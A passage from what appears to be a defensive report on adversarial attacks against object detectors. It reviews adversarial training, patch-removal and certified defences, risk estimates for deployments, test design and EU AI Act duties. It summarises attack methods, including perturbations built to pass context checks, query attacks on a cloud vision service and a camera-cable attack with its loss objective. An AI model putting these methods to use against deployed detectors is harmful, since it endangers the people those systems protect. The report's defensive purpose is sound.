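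| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 62.1 | 68.9 / 65.8 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that training a detector on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims protects it best. OSFD causes errors of any kind, while EBAD changes labels, and training on both covers the weaknesses left by training on either alone. The mixture also worked well against CAA, an attack that was not part of it.

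The mixture is only modestly better than OSFD alone, though. Averaged over all eight attack settings in the YOLOv3 tests, mAP was 69.7 per cent with the mixture and 67.0 with OSFD alone. The largest gain, 11 points, was against EBAD at 50, whose images Winter and colleagues describe as significantly distorted. At EBAD's weakest setting, the mixture made almost no difference.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the detector. The mixture lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points on YOLOv3 and 6.1 on Faster R-CNN, compared with further training on clean images. Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones recovers little accuracy and weakens the protection. This is clearly true for CAA. But with OSFD, Faster R-CNN scored 77.8 per cent on clean images and 58.0 under OSFD when only a quarter of the training images were attacked, compared with 74.5 and 67.4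 when all were attacked. A deployer who rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer that compromise.

The paper describes no attack computed on the hardened detectors, which is the experiment's main weakness. Some of the trained models did better on attacked images than on clean ones. YOLOv3 trained on EBAD at 50, for example, scored 68.7 per cent on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with EBAD at 10. This suggests that the old perturbations had become little more than familiar noise. The results are therefore good evidence of protection against an attacker who uses the public version of the model as a substitute. They are much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who queries the hardened model or trains a hardened substitute, and they don't cover patches.

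### Compression, resizing and context checks

Compression and resizing blur the pixel pattern that a perturbation depends on. As described earlier, resizing undid most of AFOG's damage to DETR, and JPEG compression weakened most images made with Square Attack. These steps take little computation, and many services already perform them for other reasons. However, Winter and colleagues think JPEG compression needs to be combined with other defences.

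Image compression may remove most of a transfer attack's perturbation if the attacker did not plan for compression. But it does little against a query-based attack if the queries are compressed too. Stronger compression would remove more of the perturbation, but also detail from small objects. Patches are harder to blur away because the attacker can change their colours by any amount.

A context check looks for objects that do not belong together, without altering the image. SCEME, as Winter and colleagues describe it, trains one autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) for each object class. Each autoencoder learns how objects of its class normally relate to their surroundings. If an attack makes the detector label a person on a crosswalk as a boat, the surroundings don't match what the "boat" autoencoder learned, and the system can reject the image.

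Attackers have already built perturbations designed to pass context checks. Winter and colleagues list ADC, a method designed to make detectors mislabel, miss or invent objects while keeping the context consistent. The zero-query attack by Cai and colleagues both produced the intended false label and passed a context check in about a quarter of attempts on detectors that the attacker had never accessed.

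Context checks are also unlikely to detect an attack that hides a pedestrian, because a street without pedestrians is normal. They may reject real but unusual scenes, such as a horse on a motorway, which a driving system particularly needs to get right.

### Finding and removing patches

A patch is confined to one area, so a defence can try to find that area and cover it before the detector runs. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch, then completes the marked shape and removes it. Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict. Patch-Agnostic Defense (PAD) needs no training on patches and looks for regions that are unrelated to the scene and differ sharply from their surroundings.

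*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested these and eight other defences, using 94 patches computed with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors. The table gives each detector's average precision for people against patches designed to hide people. NutNet, which uses a generative model to spot patches, performed best overall.

| Defence | Average AP | Worst AP | Time per image |
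|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | – |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 71 ms |

The patches came from white-box attacks, so a black-box attacker would usually start with a weaker patch. Speed is a problem for live video, because at 30 frames a second there are only 33 milliseconds to process each frame. PAD also did worse with printed patches than its digital results suggested. It tended to mistake people for patches and cover them up, which can hide them from the detector just as an attack would.

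Patch finders often miss patches unlike the ones they trained on. With the patch finder SAC in place, the detector's average precision against AdvCloak patches was 4.2 per cent. Average precision rose to 71.3 per cent after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which did not include AdvCloak.

SAC improved average precision by less than 0.2 points against two kinds of natural-looking patches, such as pictures of animals, but these patches were weak even without a defence. They left average precision at 71 to 73 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for T-SEA, so an attacker who chooses one to get past SAC gives up most of the effect. T-SEA's conspicuous patch was still more damaging with SAC in place, leaving average precision at only 49 per cent.

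Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch against it. SAC failed easily, while PAD held up fairly well. They attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes gradient-based optimisation difficult. This gives less assurance against query-based attacks, which don't use gradients. There is better reason to expect Jedi to hold up, because a patch with less varied pixels also tends to be weaker.

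### Guarantees for small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can cause a particular error. The proof covers both black-box and white-box attacks, including ones not yet invented, but it does not cover attacks beyond that limit.

Median smoothing certifies detectors against small changes spread over the whole image. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each, and takes the median of every output value. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) writes this as

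$$g(x)=\operatorname{median}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,f(x+\eta)$$

where f is one output, such as the left edge of a car's box, and η is noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker who shifts the image slightly can shift the distribution of these answers only slightly. If D is the largest total change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared colour changes (the L2 norm), then

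$$q_{\Phi(-D/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\; g(x+\delta)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(D/\sigma)}(x)\qquad\text{for all }\|\delta\|_2\le D$$

Here q_p is the value below which a share p of the noisy answers fall, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D equals σ and the middle 68 per cent of the answers put the car's left edge between pixels 98 and 105, no permitted perturbation can move the median edge outside that range. According to *LipSSD* (2026), the method gives guarantees for both box coordinates and classes.

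The limit is far below the budgets used in most attacks. A 640 by 640 image has 1,228,800 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{1{,}228{,}800}\approx 34.8$$

With σ = 0.25, which is already heavy noise, a guarantee with D = 0.25 covers a change of only about 0.06/255 per value when the change is spread evenly. At D = 34.8 with the same noise, the bounds extend to the most extreme answers possible, so the share of objects with a useful guarantee would be practically zero.

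Running the detector on many noisy copies is also slow. If a detector takes 10 milliseconds per image, 1,000 copies take 10 seconds. *Stochastic BIQA* notes that removing the noise before detection improves accuracy, but this requires even more computation. Formal verification, which calculates the worst possible output directly, is not yet a practical alternative. *LipSSD* describes work on bounding the worst-case IoU of single-object detectors, but says these methods do not yet apply to large models.

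### Guarantees against hiding patches

*DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first general method with a provable guarantee against patches that hide objects. A robustly trained classifier checks each location in the image for signs of an object, and the system raises an alert if the classifier finds an object that none of the detector's boxes covers. A patch within the guarantee's limits therefore cannot hide a certified object without triggering the alert.

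*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies only about 30 per cent of objects on Pascal VOC and 10 per cent on COCO against a single patch that covers 1 per cent of the image and is far from the object. The defence is even weaker when the attacker can put the patch on the object.

ObjectSeeker replaces the separate classifier with masks. It divides the image with evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines, blanks out the area on one side of a line, and runs an ordinary detector on the other side. Suppose a patch covers a pedestrian's legs. When the system blanks out everything below a line just above the patch, the detector can still find the pedestrian from the head and chest. The system doesn't require the patch's size, shape or position, because it blanks out each side of every line in turn. It then removes duplicate detections and merges those that remain.

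The guarantee is that the system will report a box of the right class that covers more than a set share T of the object. With b as the true box and b′ as the reported one, the condition is

$$\frac{|b\cap b'|}{|b|}>T$$

Unlike IoU, this criterion ignores any extra area in the reported box, so a box around the whole image would satisfy it for every object of that class. The guarantee suits a system that only has to detect that a pedestrian is present, but not one that estimates distance from the size of the box.

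Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certified about 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard, or two to six times as many. Combined with DetectorGuard's shares, these gains imply that ObjectSeeker certified at most roughly 70 per cent of objects on VOC and 50 per cent on COCO, even with a patch far from the object. Performance on clean images fell by only about 1 per cent. The certification procedure needs the true bounding boxes and an assumed patch size, so it can measure the certified share of a test set but can't confirm that a particular live frame is safe.

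These results cover only a single patch that hides an object from the detector while leaving part of the object visible. They don't cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. Speed is again a problem, because using 30 lines requires at least 60 extra runs of the detector.

A defence with a guarantee can still do worse against a known attack than one without. When Zheng and colleagues put one T-SEA patch in each image, YOLOv3's average precision was 69 per cent with ObjectSeeker and 87 per cent with NutNet. A deployer who chooses ObjectSeeker gets a lower score on that patch, but no redesigned patch can break its protection of the certified objects.

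### Keeping the model secret

Keeping the detector's model secret takes little effort and can make a transfer attack less effective, because perturbations tend to transfer better from a substitute model that shares the target's backbone or pretraining. A deployer who publishes the model's name makes it easier for an attacker to choose such a substitute.

Keeping a detector's model secret does not protect it against a perturbation that transfers widely. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD severely damaged most detectors without any match between the attacker's model and the target. Privately modifying a public model may not help much either, since further training on clean images barely raised mAP under OSFD. The attacker may also guess which model is in use, since developers tend to reuse a few popular ones.

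Query-based attacks don't require the attacker to know which model is in use. *PuriDefense* (2024) reports a demonstration in which the Boundary Attack, limited to 2,500 queries, fooled the label detection of Google's Vision service, whose model is secret. The altered image looked almost the same as the original. The demonstration used one image, and label detection doesn't draw boxes around objects as a detector does, but it shows that a secret model can still be open to attack through its ordinary interface.

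Keeping the model secret can also harm the deployer. An organisation that buys a detector without learning its backbone cannot choose the most informative substitute model for its own tests. If the secret leaks, replacing the model takes far longer than changing a password. Not advertising the model is sensible, but a deployer should assume that a serious attacker can identify or approximate it.

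### Attacks that nobody has tested against defences

The systematic review *Understanding Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors from a User's Perspective* (2022) identified 29 black-box attack methods and found that more than half of the recent ones had not been tested against any mitigation. Deployers therefore could not tell whether a standard defence would work against those attacks.

Testing has improved since then, but unevenly. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues provides a common test for patch defences, but its patches are white-box. Winter and colleagues tested adversarial training against four digital attacks, including some that transfer well. Neither study repeated the 2022 count, so it is unclear whether the share of untested attacks has changed.

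The clearest gap in the evidence is on defences against query-based attacks on detectors. Javeri and colleagues tested altered scores only on classifiers, and neither benchmark includes query monitoring. An organisation that adds either defence to a detection service therefore has to infer its value from results on classifiers, which return no boxes and receive far fewer streams of nearly identical pictures.

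## Judging the risk for a particular deployment

Before paying for any of these defences, a deployer needs to know how likely an attack on its system is and how much harm a successful one would do. The 2022 review *Understanding Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors from a User's Perspective*, by Midtlid, Åsheim and Li, is a sensible place to start because it considers attacks from the perspective of people who run detectors. For each of 29 attacks, it records what the attacker has to know, what the attack does, how widely it generalises and which mitigations exist.

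A deployer can use the answers to shorten the list of attacks to consider. If outsiders never see the detector's output, the deployer can rule out attacks that need its scores. If the system only counts cars, the deployer can also rule out attacks that only make the bounding boxes less precise. The researchers classed more than half of the attacks as highly generalisable and found that such attacks were becoming more common. These findings describe methods published up to 2022, not how often anyone attacks a detector.

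The risk also depends on who would attack and what the rest of the system does, which the four questions don't cover. A garden centre and a warehouse full of phones might use the same camera and get the same answers, but thieves have far more reason to study the warehouse. If the warehouse also has door sensors, an intruder the camera misses may still set off an alarm.

### How black-box is the deployment?

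Papers use "black-box" to describe attackers with quite different resources. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, quote one paper whose attacker lacks even a substitute dataset and another whose attacker already has trained models for the same task. A deployer should therefore ignore the label and work out what an outsider could get hold of.

If the deployer runs a public model unchanged, the attacker can download it and test attacks privately with full access to the model. The attacker still has to guess the score threshold, the image size and any processing before the detector. The deployer should look at white-box success rates here, even though the attacker never accesses the deployed copy.

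A public model fine-tuned on the deployer's own pictures remains similar to the original. In the YOLOv3 tests described earlier, fine-tuning helped against EBAD but hardly at all against OSFD. The deployer can't choose which attack an intruder will use, so it is safer to assume that fine-tuning adds little protection. A private list of classes might add some protection, since an attacker can't aim for a false label without knowing that it exists, but the attacker doesn't need the list to hide a person.

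If a device is on general sale, an attacker can buy one and test attacks on it as often as they like without the deployer knowing. The feedback may be crude, perhaps only an icon on a dashboard or an alert on a phone, but feedback of this kind was enough for Morgulis and colleagues to find altered signs that fooled a real car. If the manufacturer stores the model on the device without protection, a skilled attacker may also be able to copy it and develop attacks with full access to it. A software update can stop a prepared attack from working, although the attacker can update the test device too.

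A closed service that returns scores is closest to the textbook black box. It also gives the deployer the most control, because the deployer can withdraw the scores or limit queries at any time, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded.

The least exposed detectors are those that outsiders can't download, buy or query. Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" to attackers, who get no useful feedback and may not know that machine learning is involved. Their example is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including query-based ones, and few events reach the last. The final decision combines several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. An image-screening service could also limit feedback by delaying its decisions and giving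 no reasons, though this would irritate honest users.

### An attacker on the camera cable

Some attacks alter the image after the camera has captured it. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes one that uses a small Linux computer connected between a USB camera and the detector. The computer adds the same perturbation to every frame, so the attacker can compute it once, in advance, and doesn't have to print anything or account for viewing angles.

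To compute it, the attacker needs full access to the detector or a good substitute. The basic objective adds up the scores of all candidate boxes:

$$L(x)=\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)$$

Here cᵢ is the raw objectness output for candidate i, pᵢ is its raw class output, and σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1. Raising L produces many false boxes, while lowering it removes real ones. A second version also shrinks the boxes, much as Daedalus does. Wu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, which altered a camera's signal without access to the model. That attack targeted image classifiers, and its hardware could add only single-colour strips.

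For most deployers, simpler forms of tampering are a greater worry than the perturbation. Somebody who can open the camera's housing can also cut the cable or play back an hour of old footage, which would hide an intruder from every detector and from the guard. A perturbation has an advantage mainly when people watch the same feed and would notice a repeated scene. Deployers can counter both replayed footage and perturbations with ordinary security measures, such as locked housings, an alarm when the signal drops, and a link that checks that each frame came from the camera.

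### Do real attackers bother?

Researchers have doubted for years that attackers need adversarial images. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) noted that it was unclear how the usual academic threat model applied to deployed vision systems, and that attackers had other methods.

The best evidence for this view comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to an adversarial example. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at only 100 of the remaining pages and found simple tricks that attackers have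 known for decades.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who is short of time would prefer the third-placed team's approach, even though it took almost twice as many queries, the usual academic measure of an attack's effort.

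This is good evidence that simple methods often suffice, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The phishing sample consisted of pages that the detector was unsure about, so attacks that stop as soon as they cross the decision threshold would appear in it, but attacks that made the detector confident a page was harmless would not. The researchers also had to infer each attacker's method from the finished page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, points out that only the attackers could confirm those inferences. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limitation and write "we cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

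Incident records are probably even less reliable for cameras. If a patterned jacket hides a thief from a shop's detector, no alarm sounds and the shop records a theft. To report an adversarial attack, someone would have to find the footage, notice the jacket and run the detector on the footage. The database search is also more than three years old, so it can't show whether anyone has since used such methods against number-plate readers, drones or security cameras. Organisations that use these systems could ask suppliers and insurers what attacks they have seen.

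Demonstrations are much easier to find. Researchers have fooled production cars, commercial drones and Google's cloud vision service, but they chose the targets and the conditions. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible but give little indication of how often attacks happen. *A Robust and Secure Edge-Based AI System Against Adversarial Attacks*, a thesis written for the defence company Kongsberg, found that most research on detectors covered digital attacks with full access to the model. It concluded that the field would need more physical black-box attacks before adversarial attacks became a real threat to unmanned military systems. The umbrella that draws drones towards it is a step in that direction.

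*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, restates the sceptical case. It argues that outsiders can't see a detection system's gradients or query it, and that the system's inputs are too constrained to alter freely. Only the point about gradients carries over well to cameras. An attacker can buy many camera products and test them at home, and can print almost any pattern on a shirt, whereas network traffic has to remain valid.

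An attack may still be possible without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who changes a file at random and keeps the best result, which is essentially the random search that works on images.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that a cybercrime business would spend little on computing an adversarial example and much more on building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable mark. But researchers now give some of that engineering away. Wu and colleagues, for example, published the code for their hardware attack together with a toolbox for computing perturbations. A pattern that works on one popular camera could also be sold to people who couldn't have designed it.

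Most people who want to defeat a camera will probably cover their face, bend a number plate or walk round the back. The deployer can therefore expect few adversarial attempts, but their rarity is no reason to assume that an attempt would fail. The likely preference for simple methods also favours modest defences. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in protection that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

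### Estimating the loss

The expected loss over a year is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{expected loss}=N\times p\times q\times C$$

N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt fools this detector, q the chance that nothing downstream then catches the error, and C the cost of one success. Published papers mostly measure p, but often in a form that doesn't fit the deployment. The figure has to cover a whole attempt, such as one walk across a yard, rather than a single frame. It also has to measure the type of failure being assessed, because a high rate of false detections doesn't show how easily someone can hide.

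The second probability, q, is the chance that the backup fails given that the attack has already fooled the detector. If the backup is another camera running the same model, the same attack will often fool it too, so q stays close to 1 however reliable that camera normally is. A door sensor is a better backup because a printed pattern has no effect on it.

Deployers also need to subtract the errors that would have happened without the attack. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of ordinary intruders and 40 per cent of those who wear a patch. If the intruders wearing patches would have come anyway, the patch is responsible for 30 of those 40 percentage points, but if they came because they had the patch, it is responsible for all 40.

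The table applies the formula to three invented deployments. Every input is an assumption.

| Input | Image-screening service | Perimeter camera | Traffic-sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Chance of fooling the detector (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Chance that nothing catches it (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Cost of one success (C) | $500 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
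| Expected loss a year | $12,000 | $6,000 | $35,000 |

The screening service checks marketplace photographs for banned goods, and people review few of the photographs that pass. Its p is set at 0.15, below the success rate of about a quarter that Cai and colleagues reached with a single attempt, because their tests favoured the attacker.

The perimeter camera guards a warehouse, and someone tries to get past it with a printed pattern once in five years. p is 0.3, between the rates for a random patch and for P³A in the digital tests described earlier, because printing weakens a pattern. A guard or a door sensor catches half of the intruders whom the camera misses.

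The traffic-sign reader belongs to a fleet of cars. Somebody alters two stop signs a year, and 500 of the fleet's cars pass each one before the road authority replaces it. The p of 0.07 is the success rate in the tests on commercial cars. The value of q is tiny because drivers usually see the sign themselves and most missed stops don't end in a collision.

### Which input matters most?

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the expected annual loss, so the input that matters most is the one the deployer knows least about. The next table varies one input at a time over a range that seems plausible and keeps the others at their earlier values. Each cell gives the range, followed by the expected annual loss.

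| Input varied | Image-screening service | Perimeter camera | Traffic-sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20–2,000: $1,200–$120,000 | 0.02–1: $600–$30,000 | 100–5,000: $3,500–$175,000 |
| Fooling the detector | 0.05–0.5: $4,000–$40,000 | 0.1–0.6: $2,000–$12,000 | 0.01–0.2: $5,000–$100,000 |
| Nothing catches it | 0.4–1: $6,000–$15,000 | 0.1–0.9: $1,200–$10,800 | 0.0001–0.01: $3,500–$350,000 |
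| Cost | $100–$2,500: $2,400–$60,000 | $50,000–$500,000: $1,500–$15,000 | $100,000–$2 million: $7,000–$140,000 |

The number of attempts changes the answer most for the screening service and the perimeter camera. For the traffic-sign reader, the most influential factor is the chance that neither the driver nor luck prevents a collision. The success rate against the detector, which most attack papers are designed to measure, is not the most influential factor in any of the three cases. The ranges are guesses, and a deployer with a good record of past attempts might well rank the factors differently.

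A clean record is less reassuring than it looks. If attempts arrive at random at a rate of N a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-NT}$$

This falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3/T. A warehouse with no known attempt in ten years can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 attempts a year with reasonable confidence, but it cannot rule out the rate of 0.2 in the table. This assumes that staff would have noticed an attempt, and they are most likely to overlook a successful hiding attack.

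Losses can also be much more uneven than the average suggests. The stickers tested on commercial cars tended to work on every run or on none. If that holds for the fleet, each altered sign has a 7 per cent chance of fooling nearly all 500 cars and otherwise fools none. With two signs a year, at least one works in about one year in seven. The loss is zero in the other years, and the expected loss is $250,000 in a year when one sign works. An organisation that couldn't survive a year with a loss that large should spend more on prevention than the average of $35,000 suggests.

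The estimate is most useful for comparing remedies. If a different kind of sensor lowers the perimeter camera's q from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss falls from $6,000 to $1,200. A patch defence that halves p lowers it only to $3,000. The sensor also detects intruders in plain hooded jackets, who are probably far more numerous than those using adversarial patches.

The number of attempts also depends on the defences. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, says real attackers try to evade a detector only if the benefits outweigh the costs. A query-based attack at about $21 per hidden object, the estimate given earlier, wouldn't deter a seller who makes $100 from a banned listing. But photographing the goods inside a plain box costs nothing, so the seller will try that first. If the service learns to reject pictures of plain boxes, the $21 method becomes more attractive,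 and N rises even though the detector's robustness hasn't changed.

Research papers offer little help in estimating how much money and time an attacker would need. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time.

### Choosing substitutes for a test

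A deployer can replace some guesses with measurements, but no test can cover every attack. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible perturbations of a 640 by 640 image has about 1.5 million digits. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) also concludes that full coverage is infeasible, and proposes a way to choose a small number of informative tests.

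The idea is to attack the deployed model from some substitutes that resemble it closely and others that don't. Close relatives should produce the perturbations that transfer best, while distant ones may expose weaknesses that the close relatives miss. To measure resemblance, the tester runs the same images through two models and records the activations, the numbers that the models compute internally. For each model, the tester then tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of images. If K and L are the two tables, their centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

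$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two tables vary together. CKA behaves much like a correlation. It is 1 if both models treat the same pairs of images as similar, and close to 0 if the two tables have nothing to do with each other.

Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a substitute as close if its CKA is about 0.55 or more and as distant if it is about 0.35 or less. They recommend using at least three substitutes, and preferably five or more, with at least one of each kind. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, with a median of about 0.45, so only substitutes near the ends of this range count as close or distant, and a typical one is neither.

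The proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't show experimentally that tests chosen this way predict the success of real attacks. The thresholds come from convolutional networks and may not suit a transformer-based detector. Cox and Bunzel also promise estimates of risk by regression but don't give the regression. Their argument that full coverage is infeasible relies partly on results about poisoning and about a much simpler kind of model, though the conclusion would be almost as well supported without them. Using five substitutes instead of two is a good idea, but it doesn't give the "statistical significance" they mention, because the five aren't a random sample of the models that attackers use.

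Computing CKA requires the deployed model's activations, which the buyer of a closed product doesn't have. The buyer can ask the supplier to run the test, or at least to name the backbone and the pretraining. The transfer experiments described earlier suggest that a model with the same backbone and pretraining is a close substitute for the deployed one, even without a CKA test.

Testers should report the worst result as well as the average. Suppose attacks built on five substitute models fool the detector on 5, 8, 10, 12 and 45 per cent of images. The average is 16 per cent, but an attacker who uses the fifth model succeeds on 45 per cent. An attacker who can try all five succeeds on between 45 and 80 per cent of images, depending on how far the successes overlap.

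None of this covers an attacker who can query the detector. A deployer with a public interface should also run a query-based attack, such as Square Attack, on its own service, allowing as many queries as an ordinary account could make before a limit or a monitor stopped it. This tests the model and the query controls together.

### Trials with the whole system

Digital tests are cheap and can rule out weak attacks before anyone prints a pattern. They can't show how a pattern looks through a particular camera, so an organisation concerned about adversarial patches also needs a physical trial. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) note that evasion attacks can be sensitive to an object's type, orientation, position and scale. A trial should vary all of these and the lighting. A pattern that works only at noon,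 from straight ahead and at 5 metres poses little risk to a car park but may pose a large one to a turnstile.

Every trial also needs two controls, in which the same person walks the same route without a pattern and again with a random pattern of the same size. The first gives the detector's ordinary miss rate. The second shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body with something colourful.

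The alarm rule, the tracker, the other sensors and the operator should all be working as usual, and it helps if the operator doesn't know the day of the trial. The share of walks that raise no alarm measures p × q directly. The detector's logs show how often the detector itself failed, so the tester can separate p from q. If the detector missed 12 of 40 walks and the whole system missed 3, then p is about 0.3 and q about 0.25.

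Small trials leave a lot of doubt. If all 30 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the warehouse's clean record. The attempts also need to differ from one another, because 30 walks in the same jacket on the same afternoon are closer to one repeated test than to 30 separate ones. A deployer should repeat the trial after any change to the model, the camera settings or the alarm rule, because each can change the result.

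### Legal duties and official guidance

Managing this risk will soon be a legal duty for some deployments in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article does not set a required level of robustness or security. Measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a written estimate like the one above is useful evidence of why a provider chose them.

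The article also requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. A deployer should also ask for attack tests, because a high mAP on clean images does not predict performance under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues that the legal terms should match those of machine-learning research more closely. Article 15 leaves much of the detail to future benchmarks and measurement methods, which the Commission is to encourage.

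These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports, and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
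| Systems built into products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these standards will create a presumption of conformity, so a provider who follows them can assume the system meets the corresponding duties unless someone shows otherwise.

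The same detector may be high-risk in one deployment and not in another, because the classification depends on its use. A marketplace's check for banned goods probably falls under neither date, and the same may be true of a traffic-sign reader. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the 2028 date applies to section A of Annex I, whereas motor vehicles are in section B and have their own approval rules.

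Most of the duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. A deployer's main duties are in Article 26, which requires it to use the system according to its instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the deployer must monitor the system, put competent people in charge of it and, if a risk appears, inform those concerned and suspend its use. A deployer who discovers that a printed pattern reliably hides people from a high-risk system may therefore have to stop using it.

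Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that a deployer can also become a provider if it meets the criteria in Article 25(1), one of which is substantially modifying the system. An organisation that fine-tunes a detector for a high-risk use should therefore check whether it has become a provider. This applies even if the detector is open-source, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts open-source systems in general, but not those put into service as high-risk systems.

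Outside the EU's rules, two non-binding American references help with planning. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, is useful for listing attack routes that don't involve perturbations, such as stealing the model or breaking into the machine that runs it. The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists six capabilities an attacker might have. The ones relevant to evasion are control over the input and the ability to query the model, so a deployer can start by writing down who has either.

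In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also warn that many defences are based on experience, not proof. A new attack may defeat a defence that has appeared to work, so a deployer should repeat its tests when researchers publish a stronger attack, even if its own system hasn't changed.
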